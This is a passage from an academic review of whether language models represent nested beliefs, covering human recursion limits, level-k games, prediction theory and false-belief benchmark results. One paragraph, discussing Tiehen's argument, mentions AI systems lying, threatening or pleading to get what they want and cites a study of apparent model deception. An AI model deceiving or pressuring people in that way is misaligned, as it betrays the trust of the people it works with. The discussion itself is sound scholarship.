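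The two results can mostly be reconciled if they measure different skills. People can tell which of two continuations fits a drama about who fancies whom, even when describing the drama exactly would take seven layers. Few can work out five layers unaided when the characters' beliefs differ and the gist of the story gives no clue. The second skill is closer to what recursive theory of mind means, so O'Grady's seven layers are not a safe estimate of human depth. *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* reports that difficulty starts much lower, with teenage and young adult participants already finding third-order false beliefs clearly harder than second-order ones.

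Van Duijn defends the broken chains that O'Grady and colleagues rejected. He argues that stories link people's perspectives in many ways besides nesting them, so a question made of several shorter claims may better test whether somebody understood the story. That is a fair point about understanding stories, but it doesn't help measure how deeply people nest perspectives. The dispute continues. In *What makes social abilities sophisticated?*, a reply to Dunbar, Apperly (2025) calls the evidence for very deep nesting weak. He also worked on the Wilson study, so his verdict is not independent.

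### Depth in games

Economists infer depth from what people choose. In one well-known game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Level-k reasoning is a way of sorting players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player picks at random, so a crowd of them would average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, which is about 33. A level-2 player expects everybody else to be at level 1, and picks 22. In general, a level-*k* player picks

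50 × (2/3)^*k*,

which gives 15 at level 3 and 10 at level 4. Players who carried on for ever would pick 0.

Wilson and colleagues, drawing on work by Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), write that most people who play once pick a number between 20 and 35. That fits levels 1 and 2, and results from other economic games also suggest one or two levels. Group averages reach level 4 or 5 only when the players are highly analytical or the rewards are large. The level assigned to a guess depends on the starting point. Wilson and colleagues start their worked example at 67, two-thirds of the highest possible number. A guess of 30 is two steps from 67 (67 to 44 to 30), but only about one step from an average of 50.

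Levels in a game also differ from layers in a story. A level-1 player only has to guess what others will do. A level-2 player thinks the others expect an average of 50, which is one layer of belief, not counting the player's own. A nested belief first appears at level 3, with a guess of about 15, so most players' choices give no sign of one.

The players may still be capable of it. Somebody who can reason ten steps ahead should still pick 20 if she expects the average to be 30, since picking 0 would lose. Her choice depends on how deeply she expects the others to think.

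Repeated play can instead make people seem to reason more deeply than they do. If the first round averages 30, the winning number is 20. A player who expects everybody to move to 20 next time picks 13, and after a few more rounds like this the guesses are close to 0. Guesses that low look like ten steps of reasoning, but each round took only one new step. We also can't tell from the choices whether a player was considering the others' beliefs or just predicting their behaviour.

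### Stories, games and ordinary talk

Mary can let John know that it is raining by saying so or by handing him an umbrella. Even this is recursive on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication, because Mary intends John to recognise that she intends him to believe it is raining. O'Grady and colleagues take their results to show that people could manage this easily. Wilson and colleagues remove that support for Grice's account, but they don't refute it. Some theorists think that such everyday exchanges need no recursion at all. Others think that a specialised mental system handles them, and that people can't use this system for puzzles about drawings.

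Van Duijn thinks people normally leave these layers unexamined, as part of what they jointly take for granted, and work them out only when something goes wrong, as when John asks why he has been given an umbrella. Neither kind of experiment tests this. In the story tests, including O'Grady's films, people judge a scene they are not part of, and the questions point them to the minds that matter. Players of the guessing game have a stake in what others think, but they don't talk to each other.

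Recordings of speech suggest that people rarely put deep nesting into words. Van Duijn reports that ten million words of recorded Dutch speech contain no sentence with four or more nested clauses about mental states. Stories can go deeper by spreading the layers over many sentences. Dunbar counts five orders, including the audience's own, when the audience of *Othello* follows what Iago wants Othello to imagine about Desdemona and Cassio. Wilson and colleagues suspect that part of a playwright's skill is building such a chain scene by scene, so the audience never has to hold all of it in mind at once.

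## Arguments over whether predicting human text requires nested beliefs

People choose their words based on what they think their readers know. If Amy thinks Ben has heard about the surprise party for Carol, she writes "bring the candles". If she thinks he hasn't, she explains the plan first, and she may add "Carol still thinks we're going to the cinema" so that he doesn't give the secret away. Amy's note would be easier to predict if we knew what she believes Ben believes.

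### The case for necessity

The story of Ayla and Murat gives a stricter form of this argument. In the original, Ayla moves the chocolate from the drawer to the toy box without noticing Murat at the window. In a second version, she looks up and their eyes meet. Both versions then continue identically for ten pages, until the narrator writes "Ayla was sure that Murat would look in the". The next word is very likely "drawer" in the first version and "toy" in the second.

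A perfect predictor gives every possible next token its true probability. It must give different probabilities at the end of the two versions, so its internal state there must differ too. The glance affects the last word only because it changes what Ayla thinks Murat believes. The same reasoning applies wherever different nested beliefs make different words likely, so a perfect predictor must be sensitive to every nested belief that affects what people write.

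The best-known claim of this kind comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2023), he said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He added that people have thoughts, feelings and ideas, all of which "could be deduced from next-token prediction". But a predictor might be able to deduce these without needing to, and Sutskever did not mention beliefs about beliefs.

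Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the more careful claim that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of people in the text, and that these representations then influence the words the model produces. For example, to plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else an author with this belief would believe, though hardly anybody holds it.

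Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labeling who wrote what. A linear formula applied to the network's internal state partway through an article could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for articles by A-type authors, the network produced statements from A 89% of the time.

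The network learned about its authors because that helped it predict the next statement. But these authors have beliefs only about the world, not about readers or other authors. The experiment therefore supports the claim that predicting text can lead a model to represent first-order beliefs, but not the claim that it leads to nested ones. Andreas describes the representations that researchers had found in real models as narrow slices, useful for specific tasks.

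### How much nesting communication involves

Theories of communication are meant to explain why predicting text would require nested beliefs. On Grice's account, even someone handing over an umbrella may intend the other person to recognise the intention behind the act. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, give another example, in which Bob says that some of the papers have been graded. To conclude that Bob means "not all", the listener has to know that Bob knows that the listener knows what Bob would have said if he had meant all of them.

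Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson go further in their relevance theory. As Jones and colleagues explain it, everyday communication relies in principle on a fourth-order representation. For example, when Mary shows Peter her empty glass, Peter believes that Mary wants him to know that she wants him to know that it is empty. Peter's belief contains four nested mental states, two of wanting and two of knowing. If Mary were telling him about somebody's thoughts, there would be more.

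Working through all of this would take more nesting for an ordinary sentence than many adults can manage in a story where the characters' beliefs differ. Sperber and Wilson don't think people do it every time. Both sides only need to be able to work out what they share. Mary can show her glass out of habit, and a predictor that has learned the habit can predict what she does without nesting any beliefs.

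*Doing Things with Words* (2025) requires less nesting, treating second-order beliefs, such as what John believes Mark believes, as the crucial part of theory of mind in communication. This is a safer premise for the argument that predicting text requires nested beliefs, because most adults can handle two layers.

### What a perfect predictor has to keep apart

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call the intuition behind Sutskever's remark "natural, but not formal". They get a formal version from computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. The theory groups together histories that give the same probabilities for all possible futures, and calls each group a causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, showed that causal states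 are the smallest set of states that allows accurate prediction. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, any other grouping that captures all the predictive information only subdivides the causal states. The two versions of Ayla's story have different likely futures, so a perfect predictor must distinguish them.

Shai and colleagues illustrate the theory with a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know which comes next. Suppose she sees a 0. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as a random digit that happened to be 0, so she gives a probability of 2/3 to a 1 coming next. In general, she revises her probabilities by the rule

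η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

where η lists her probabilities for the hidden states, T(x) gives the chance of each move between states that produces the digit x, and **1** is a column of ones that adds up the results. Shai and colleagues call η a belief state.

Two different belief states can give the same prediction for the next digit. After "01", the watcher knows that a random digit comes next. After "10", she doesn't know whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. The chance of a 0 is one half in both cases, but the chances for the digits after that differ.

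Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences like this and found that a linear formula could recover the belief states from the networks' internal activity. In one of their processes, two random digits come before a third that depends on both, and many different belief states give the same next-digit prediction. The network trained on this process kept information that would only become useful later. Distances inside the network closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-digit predictions (0.31).

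But nobody in these sequences believes anything, and "belief" here means only an observer's probabilities about a simple machine. To apply the theory to fiction, we have to treat Ayla's belief about Murat as part of the hidden state that produces the text, which seems reasonable. Still, the theory only requires the predictor to distinguish contexts with different futures. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that every prediction method groups histories in some way. A giant table that listed the right probabilities for each possible context would group them correctly without working out any beliefs.

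A transformer can also easily distinguish the two contexts, because the sentence about the glance is still in its input when it reaches the last word. It doesn't need to have stored a conclusion about Ayla earlier. Turning that sentence into the right probabilities is harder, and the theory doesn't specify how a predictor does this.

A defender of necessity can reply that no such table could exist. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, give a sense of the scale. They studied entailment, the relation between two sentences when the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other. In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Sentence *x* then entails sentence *y* exactly when

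p(*xy*) = p(*xx*),

that is, when following *x* with *y* is as likely as saying *x* twice. Merrill and colleagues proved a similar result for "Gricean" speakers, who try to be informative and brief. An ideal language model of such speakers would therefore contain enough information to recover what entails what.

Learning these probabilities by counting becomes impractical as sentences get longer. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences would take about 10^10 sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training set. For ten-word sentences it would take about 10^17, or ten million such training sets. A predictor of long texts therefore has to generalise from its training text. The most plausible argument that prediction requires nested beliefs is that tracking them is the best way to generalise.

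I think that is plausible but unproven, because the co-presence rule is also compact and generalises to new stories. The rule fails in cases like Carol's unnoticed peek into the tin, so whether training favours nested beliefs over the rule depends partly on how often human text contains such cases.

### Getting to 75% with and without recursion

Rational Speech Act theory expresses Grice's kind of reasoning as calculations. The listener uses a model of the speaker, who uses a model of a listener. Suppose "all the papers are graded" and "some but not all of the papers are graded" are equally likely before Bob says "some of the papers are graded".

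1. A literal listener only rules out what is false. "Some" is true in both situations, so she gives each a probability of 1/2. "All" is true only if every paper is graded, so she gives that situation a probability of 1.
2. Bob chooses among true sentences in proportion to how much probability the literal listener would give to the real situation. If all the papers are graded, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 1, so he says "some" a third of the time. If only some are graded, he always says "some".
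3. The real listener reasons backwards from Bob's choice. The probability that "some" means "not all" is 1 / (1 + 1/3), which is 75%.

A learner that only counts how texts continue, with no model of Bob or anyone else, can also arrive at 75%. It might read 600 notes by writers who choose their words as Bob does, 300 for each situation. All 300 writers with ungraded papers write "some", and so do 100 of the others. Of the 400 notes that say "some", 300 (75%) continue in ways that fit "not all", such as "I'll do the rest tonight".

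The learner would also correctly predict writers who reason more deeply. If Bob expects his listener to make the 75% inference, he says "some" only a fifth of the time when all the papers are graded, and the probability of "not all" rises to about 83%. The learner's counts change in the same way, so its predictions reflect the depth of the writers' reasoning even though it does no recursive reasoning itself.

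The two methods differ in unfamiliar cases. Suppose Bob has looked at only three of the ten papers. His "some" no longer suggests "not all", because he doesn't know about the other seven. A listener who considers what Bob knows can infer this immediately, while the counting learner needs to have read enough notes by people who hadn't checked everything.

Arguments of this kind also depend on a correct theory of how people write. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the entailment test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. In theory, someone who has written "I have two cats" should rarely add "I have a cat", because the reader already knows. The test detected entailment well above chance on general collections of sentence pairs, and models that predicted text better did better on it. But entailed sentences tended to be more likely continuations,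 the opposite of what the theory predicts.

This seems to happen because people repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. In six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. By a conservative estimate, at most about 0.005% would if writers always avoided redundancy. Models learn from what people write, so a theory that assumes writers carefully track what their readers know can mislead us about what prediction requires.

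### How strongly training rewards nested beliefs

Real language models are not perfect predictors, and they can afford to ignore a distinction if it rarely affects the next word. An illustrative calculation shows how small the cost might be. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a nested belief. On those tokens the right word has a probability of 95% and a wrong one 5%, but the model can't tell which is which and gives each 50%. Its extra loss on such a token is

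0.95 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.49 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Averaged over all tokens, that is about 0.000005 nats, or five millionths. For comparison, Merrill, Wu and colleagues cite Claude Shannon's low estimate that English carries 0.4 nats per character, which comes to about 1.6 nats for a four-character token.

A model that did not represent nested beliefs at all would have almost the same average loss as one that handled them perfectly, so a low average loss is not evidence that a model represents them.

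The small average benefit doesn't show that a model can't learn to track nested beliefs. A training run on ten trillion tokens would include 100 million that depend on a nested belief, which is a lot of examples. A longer run would include more, but the average reduction in loss would stay at five millionths of a nat per token, and the network would still have to use its limited capacity for whatever reduces the loss most.

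The true reward could be smaller or larger. If a shortcut such as the co-presence rule already gives the right probabilities in nine out of ten of these cases, tracking nested beliefs improves prediction only in the tenth, and the average reward falls to half a millionth of a nat. But nested beliefs may affect far more than one token in 100,000, since they influence what people leave unsaid as well as what they say. A network that already tracks what each character believes might also need little extra machinery to track what one character thinks another believes.

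### Simpler accounts of mindreading

Some psychologists doubt that people reason much about nested beliefs. If writers don't, their text will contain fewer traces of such reasoning for a model to learn from. Jones and colleagues describe Cecilia Heyes's idea of "submentalizing", in which general processes of attention and spatial perception produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. For example, you might look at a box because someone else's gaze drew your eye to it, without thinking about what they see. Others suggest that people infer shared attention from eye contact, or associate shared knowledge with speakers in general instead of tracking it for each pair of people.

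Jones and colleagues point out that this debate is hard to settle without explicit models of the simpler processes and their predictions. The simpler processes also seem better suited to live conversation than to planned writing, since a novelist who spends months planning a deception in a plot has time to work out what each character thinks the others know.

Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly propose a middle position, which they discuss with their critics in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*. They argue that someone with a "minimal theory of mind" can pass the false-belief test without a concept of belief, by tracking "registration", a relation between a person, an object and a place. For example, Max registers his chocolate in the blue cupboard when he encounters it there, and this registration later guides where he looks for it.

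Minimal theory of mind should fail in certain cases, including mistaken identity. If Max doesn't realise that his neighbour and the masked man at the party are the same person, a record of who is where won't capture what he believes. Butterfill cites an experiment in which younger children failed to track such false beliefs. The co-presence rule resembles registration extended to groups, so stories about mistaken identity might also reveal when a model relies on that rule.

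A still simpler account uses only behaviour rules, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli have defended this kind of explanation for animals that seem to read minds. Andrew Whiten answers that an animal can do better with an intervening variable, a single internal state that connects many kinds of evidence to many kinds of behaviour. If there are ten ways to learn where the food is and ten ways to act on it, separate rules would need 100 connections, while a variable for "knows where the food is" would need only 20. This saving is a reason to expect training to produce something like a belief variable in a language model.

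But such a variable need not represent a belief. In the symposium, Tad Zawidzki argues that an animal could simplify its predictions in much the same way by grouping behaviours according to their goals and what the other animal has had access to. Butterfill also concedes that he and Apperly were wrong to accept Whiten's criterion as sufficient, because something plainly non-mental, such as having eaten, can also link one behaviour to another. So if researchers found a variable inside a language model that linked what Ayla saw to what she expects of Murat, they would still have to show that it worked like a belief.

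Cameron Buckner objects that defenders of behaviour rules can invent a rule to fit nearly any result. He proposes testing whether an animal can keep learning new cues to the same mental state. In a similar test for a model, a researcher could describe an imaginary device that lets its owner see through other people's eyes, then ask what Ayla thinks Murat knows if she finds one in his pocket. A fixed list of rules about rooms and windows would not help the model answer.

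### Mental states and mental words

The philosopher Justin Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) that language models have no theory of mind. If he is right, models can predict text as well as they do now without a theory of mind.

Tiehen's argument starts from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Church records from Murcia, Spain, show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This correlation fits the idea that prayer caused the rain. It also fits the explanation favoured by the economists who studied the records, which is that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. Pearl holds that no system can choose between these explanations from such data unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and that standard deep learning models start with none. Tiehen adds that theory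 of mind is a theory of how mental states cause behaviour, so a system that can't understand causes can't have one.

He then applies this to assertion, which he thinks requires the nested intentions Grice described. A language model without theory of mind can't have intentions about beliefs or intentions, so it can produce the sentence "It is raining" but can't assert it.

Tiehen distinguishes mental states from mental words to explain why models still do well on tests. Nobody can observe Joanna's pain directly, but the word "pain" appears in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain". A model can learn how words like "pain" and "believes" are associated with other words, and use those associations to answer test questions.

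This explanation works best where the text states the mental state. In Ayla's story, the decisive sentence says only that two people's eyes met, and the predictor has to get from that to a belief the story never mentions. Associations might still be enough, since words like "knew" or "realised" often follow a glance in stories, but they would have to take into account who saw whom.

Tiehen assumes Pearl's claim about deep learning but acknowledges that other researchers dispute it. One reason to doubt the claim is that human text describes what happened when people intervened and states what causes what, as well as recording which events happened together. The economists' explanation of the rain in Murcia is one such causal statement. Researchers still disagree about whether learning to predict these statements amounts to understanding causes. Tiehen also assumes that people understand each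 other through a causal theory, and sets aside the view that they do it by simulation.

He argues that a system with theory of mind would constantly use it to get what it wants, by lying, threatening, pleading or trading information, and that such behaviour would be evidence against his view. He finds little sign of it, but his main examples date from 2023, and he grants that a 2024 study of apparent deception by a model is relevant. Even if models never behaved this way, that would be only weak evidence that they lack theory of mind, because a system could understand what people believe without having a goal that lying would serve. A base model, which is trained only to continue text, could easily be such a system.

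Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, reply to the more general complaint that these systems only predict the next word. They agree that models are trained only to do this, but say it doesn't show what a model represents in order to make its predictions. For example, a model given "The capital city of the Netherlands is" can represent how the phrases fit together and how Amsterdam relates to the Netherlands, though nobody trained it to do either. They don't claim that this means the model really understands the sentence.

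The training objective alone doesn't settle whether a model represents nested beliefs, because the model may predict the right word either by representing them or by some other method.

Van Dijk and colleagues also see a problem with settling the matter by testing. Researchers can't separate language from thought when they test a language model, because the stories, questions and answers are all text. They can do so with people who have lost much of their language to aphasia. Some of these people can still reason about what others think, and researchers can test them on other kinds of thinking without words.

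## What models trained only on text prediction achieve

A text-based test can show how much a model can learn from text alone, though it can't separate the model's language from its thinking. A base model has no social experience and no built-in concept of belief, so if it completes sentences about beliefs the way people do, the text it learned from must contain the information needed to do so.

### The distributional baseline

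In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a measurement called a distributional baseline. They used a model's word probabilities to estimate what text statistics could explain, then checked whether people's answers depended on anything more.

They wrote 12 stories in which one character puts something away and another moves it. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, while he watches or while he is out. The last sentence is "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the reader supplies the next word. Each story has 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions vary which place the text mentions first and last, so the crude rule "name the first place", which works for the story about Max's chocolate, gives the right answer for only half of the passages.

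Let *L* be the logarithm of the model's probability for the old place (the box) minus the logarithm of its probability for the new place (the basket). The analysis then predicts what people say:

log-odds that a person names the old place = *a* + *bL* + *cK* + …

Here *K* is 1 if Sean missed the move and 0 if he saw it, and the dots stand for details of wording. If the model's probabilities fully account for people's sensitivity to what Sean saw, adding *cK* to an equation that already includes *L* should not improve the prediction. If it does, people are responding to what Sean saw in a way the model's probabilities don't capture.

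The main model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, preferred the right place in 74.5% of the passages, while people named it 82.7% of the time. Adding *K* still improved the prediction of people's answers, so Trott and colleagues concluded that language statistics can produce some sensitivity to false beliefs, but not all of the sensitivity that people show.

The human score depends on which participants are counted. The study recruited 1,156 people online, had each complete one passage, and kept 613 in its analysis. Most of the others had failed a check on where the object was at the start and the end. Human accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below the model's, when the analysis included those people and removed only answers that named neither place. Excluding them seems reasonable, since three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check named neither place, which suggests that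 people weren't reading. But it means that the human score represents attentive people, not everyone recruited.

More seriously for the question here, text-davinci-002 is not a base model, because OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions. When Trott and colleagues let the models produce any word, text-davinci-002 got 73.4% right and davinci, the base model of the same size, 60.4%.

### First-order beliefs in 41 models

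Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 models whose weights anyone can download, 20 of them base models and 21 instruction-tuned. They used the same 192 passages and human answers.

In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably in the right direction depending on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best score was 74.5%, the same as text-davinci-002's four years earlier. Whether the character had seen the move still helped to predict people's answers after the analysis accounted for any one model's probabilities.

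OLMo 2 13B scored highest, and its base version did as well as its instruction-tuned ones. This is better evidence about text prediction than the GPT-3 result, because the base version had no instruction tuning that could explain its score. The model has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), less than a tenth as many as davinci.

Most base models did much worse. The instruction-tuned models averaged 59.4%, which implies an average of about 53% for the base models. Tuning may not be the cause of this gap, because the base group includes the Pythia family, which has no tuned versions. Tuning made no reliable difference once the analysis controlled for model size and the amount of training text. Asking the tuned models a question, instead of having them complete a sentence, raised their average only to 62%.

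Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher with each tenfold increase in parameters. There is little sign that this trend continues in larger models, though if it did, they would soon reach the human score. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, including base and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character had seen, but they scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, and none beat the 13-billion-parameter OLMo.

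### "Thinks" and "looks in"

In the earlier study, GPT-3 favoured the book's old location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" and its new location after "Sean goes to get the book from the", regardless of what Sean had seen. In 2026 Trott and colleagues used the same passages and found that people do this too, a habit that text statistics may explain.

With "thinks", the odds that a person named the old place were about 2.8 times as high (a coefficient of −1.02 on the logarithmic scale). The models' median coefficient was nearly the same, at −1.08. The models ranged so widely, from −11.67 to 1.5, that a human value within that range would mean little, but it was also near the middle of their distribution, with 49% of the models on one side of it. For the effect of what Sean had seen, the human value was far outside the range of all 41 models.

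The likely reason is that writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong. A writer who knew Sean was right could have written "Sean knows", so "thinks" suggests that he isn't. A reader could infer this by asking why the writer chose the weaker verb. A model can also learn it from how often "thinks" appears with mistaken beliefs, just as a learner that only counts can learn what Bob means by "some".

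No single word indicates whether Sean saw the move. The reader has to combine his leaving the room with what Anna did while he was out, and Trott and colleagues suggest that this is harder to learn from text. The contrast also supports the method, because it shows that a distributional baseline can account for some human effects but not others.

### Nested beliefs up to seven levels

Both of those studies test only first-order beliefs. Jones and colleagues applied the method to nested beliefs, using the stories that O'Grady and colleagues had filmed. They presented everything as text and kept both the questions about mental states and the control questions about things like possession.

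Their first experiment tested people. The researchers worried that the original format, a choice between two continuations, made the questions too easy. When the options differ only in whether Stephen knows what Elaine knows, a reader who remembers that Stephen didn't know something involving Elaine can choose correctly without following the rest. The reader can also assume that whatever both options contain is true. So some participants saw a single continuation and judged whether it fitted the story.

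The final sample was 117 students, excluding nine who took notes and two who got too many of the easiest questions wrong. Students who chose between two options got 85% of the mental-state questions right, and those who judged single statements got 81%. Both groups scored above chance at all seven levels.

Participants also don't seem to have learned answers as they went along, even though a deeper question often contains the answer to a shallower one. They didn't improve over the course of a story's questions, and the true-or-false group got 78.9% right on the first question after each story. Unlike O'Grady's students, the two-option group got worse as the levels increased, but their accuracy fell even faster on the control questions.

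Judging one statement at a time doesn't stop a reader from using the partial chains that Wilson and colleagues found in these questions, so Jones and colleagues go too far in concluding that people can follow seven levels. The scores are still useful for comparing people with a model, but they don't establish how many levels either was following.

### GPT-3 on the same questions

The second experiment gave the two-option questions to text-davinci-002. Jones and colleagues fed it the story and measured how probable it found each continuation. Some continuations are improbable simply because they are long or use rare words, so the score compares each one's probability with and without the story:

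score = log P(continuation | story) − log P(continuation).

Suppose the right continuation has a log-probability of −75 without the story and −60 after it, and the wrong one has −70 and −58. The wrong one is more probable after the story, but the story raises the log-probability of the right one by 15 and that of the wrong one by only 12, so the model counts as correct.

The model answered 73% of the mental-state questions correctly, and 87% of the participants did better. Almost all of the gap between the model and people came from the deeper questions. Up to level four, the model scored 86% and people scored 87%. Assuming every level counts equally, the model scored about 56% at levels five to seven, which is close to guessing, and people scored about 82%. On the control questions, the model stayed above 80% through level seven.

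Each level had only 16 observations, all from the same four stories. The model's 75% score at level two was not statistically distinguishable from chance, although its scores at levels three and four were clearly above chance. With more stories, the sharp drop after level four might therefore look more gradual. Memorisation is less likely to be a problem, because telling GPT-3 where a story came from did not help it reproduce the second half from the first.

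The match with people up to level four belongs to the instruction-tuned model, as a comparison with the base version makes clear.

| Test | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order passages, any word allowed (Trott and colleagues) | 60.4% | 73.4% | 82.7% |
| Mental-state questions, levels one to seven (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 73% | 85% |

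OpenAI has not said exactly what the tuning data contained. Training on it could have taught the model something about mental states, or just made it better at using what it had already learned from text. Jones and colleagues present the study as a test of language statistics and left out later models trained on people's ratings, but instruction tuning also adds something beyond text prediction. The results for davinci alone suggest that a model trained only on text prediction performs well below people.

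Size helped the base models much less on the mental-state questions than on the control questions. From ada, the smallest of the four, to davinci, accuracy rose from 73% to 95% on the control questions but only from 63% to 65% on the mental-state questions. So a model trained only on text can follow a long chain, at least one about who owns what. The stories may state who owns something more explicitly than what somebody has noticed, in which case part of this difference comes from having to make inferences, not from reasoning about minds.

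In the table, text-davinci-002 did no better on first-order passages than on questions with up to seven levels, and it scored 86% on levels one to four, well above its result with Sean's book. The drama stories probably give more clues to the right answer, since it would be odd for a model to understand fourth-order beliefs better than first-order ones. In the first-order passages, both places are equally plausible unless the reader tracks who saw what.

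Even where the model scored as well as people, different questions were hard for it. The correlation between its preference for the right answer and people's accuracy was 0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. People also stayed above chance at every level after the analysis controlled for the model's probabilities. Jones and colleagues take this to mean that the model and people reached their answers differently. The result suggests this, but when people get most questions right, there is little variation to predict, so even a good account of how they answer would produce a modest correlation.

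### How often people write about nested beliefs

Whether a base model should have learned to follow five levels depends on how often they appeared in its training text. No one seems to have published a count of how often ordinary text reports one person's belief about another's belief, so the earlier figure of one token in 100,000 is an assumption and could be far off. Van Duijn's evidence from Dutch speech covers only deeper nesting.

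In *Validating judgments of perspective embedding*, Whalen, Zunshine and colleagues (2016) point out that fiction often leaves readers to infer mental states from what characters do. Counting verbs such as "thinks" and "knows" would miss those states. They suggest that readers generally need to track at least three levels of mental states to follow a plot at all. For example, Tom Sawyer doesn't want his friends to know that he hates whitewashing the fence. The levels can include wishes and feelings, so three levels doesn't necessarily mean three nested beliefs.

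They also tested how well readers agree on the number of levels. After two hours of training, twelve literature students rated 387 sentences that the researchers had written to contain between zero and five levels. Their ratings matched the intended level 74.5% of the time and came within one level 94.2% of the time. The disagreements show why counting levels would be hard. Three students gave a level to a motorcycle that "whizzed through space", at least one of them because whizzing implies that someone is there to hear it. One sentence intended as level five got an average rating of 3.17, and the researchers came to agree that it had only three or four.

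Agreement was lower on the opening of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which was not written for an experiment. A reliable count of nesting in novels would need several trained readers for each passage and would still have a wide margin of error. Without such a count, nobody can tell whether davinci did badly on deep questions because text contains too few examples or because it failed to learn from the many it had.

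### What a match or a gap can show

A distributional baseline shows where the information for an answer could come from, but not how the model uses it. The base OLMo model might have scored 74.5% by representing beliefs, or by following a rule like "name the place where the character last saw the object", which would give the correct answer for all 192 passages.

Trott and colleagues describe three ways to interpret a model's success. Someone who credits infants and apes with understanding beliefs because they pass such tests could credit the model on the same grounds. Someone who is sure that no language model could understand beliefs would have to conclude that the test is faulty. A third view is that the test is valid for people but not for models. Trott and colleagues don't choose between these views, but they recommend a strategy from animal research. It uses many cues to the same mental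 state, such as closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head, so that a rule tied to one kind of story is not enough to pass.

The leftover effect in all 41 models shows that they do the task less well than people, which the accuracy scores had already shown, but it doesn't show that people use a different kind of process. Suppose a model works out what Sean believes exactly as people do, but loses track in a quarter of the passages. In those passages, *K* would still predict people's answers better than the model's probabilities do, and we would conclude from the analysis that text statistics don't account for the human effect.

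The amount of training text complicates both readings. Trott and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 had seen more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard. Even if the model matched people perfectly, that would not show that children could learn about beliefs from language alone. Models still fall short of people after so much text, which suggests that people also rely on something else, perhaps social experience or something innate. But children also hear language while watching the people it is about, and may learn more from each word than a model does.

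Trott and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest commercial systems would probably score higher on these passages. They left those systems out because the companies disclose too little about how they train them.

Davinci's low scores matter more than the leftover effects for deciding whether predicting text requires representing nested beliefs. The model was among the best text predictors of its time, yet it got only 65% on the mental-state questions, where guessing gives 50%. A model can evidently become good at predicting text in general while handling these questions poorly. We would expect this, since getting nested beliefs right improves overall prediction very little. The result counts against the idea that any good predictor must represent nested beliefs reliably, but not against the claim that a perfect predictor would have to be sensitive to them.

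## Nested-belief tests: the scores, and what remains when shortcuts are removed

Researchers have since tested models far stronger than davinci on nested beliefs, and most of these models had been further trained to follow instructions. Scores range from near zero to better than those of adults. Some of the tests are harder than others, and they also differ in how many of a question's layers of belief a respondent has to work out to answer correctly.

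### Two tests with opposite results

HI-TOM, a test that He and colleagues reported in 2023, gave the more pessimistic result. A script generated its 120 stories. Five characters enter a room, and each may move an object to another container before leaving. A story has up to three of these rounds, and in half of the stories the characters mislead each other about where the object is. Each story comes with five questions, one at each order from zero to four, and the model picks from a list of 15 places.

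GPT-4 scored highest of the four models, with 58% correct when answering directly and 60% with a chain-of-thought prompt, which tells a model to write out its steps before answering. The other three scored between 32% and 46%. He et al. questioned claims that these models have genuine theory of mind, especially at higher orders.

Their most striking graph shows GPT-4's "joint accuracy" falling from nearly perfect at order 0 to nearly zero at order 4. Joint accuracy counts an answer as right only if the model also got every lower-order question about the same story right, so it can't increase as the order rises. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly would score 80% at order 0 and 33% at order 4, even though the deeper questions were no harder for it. Ordinary accuracy also fell, so the scoring explains only part of the decline.

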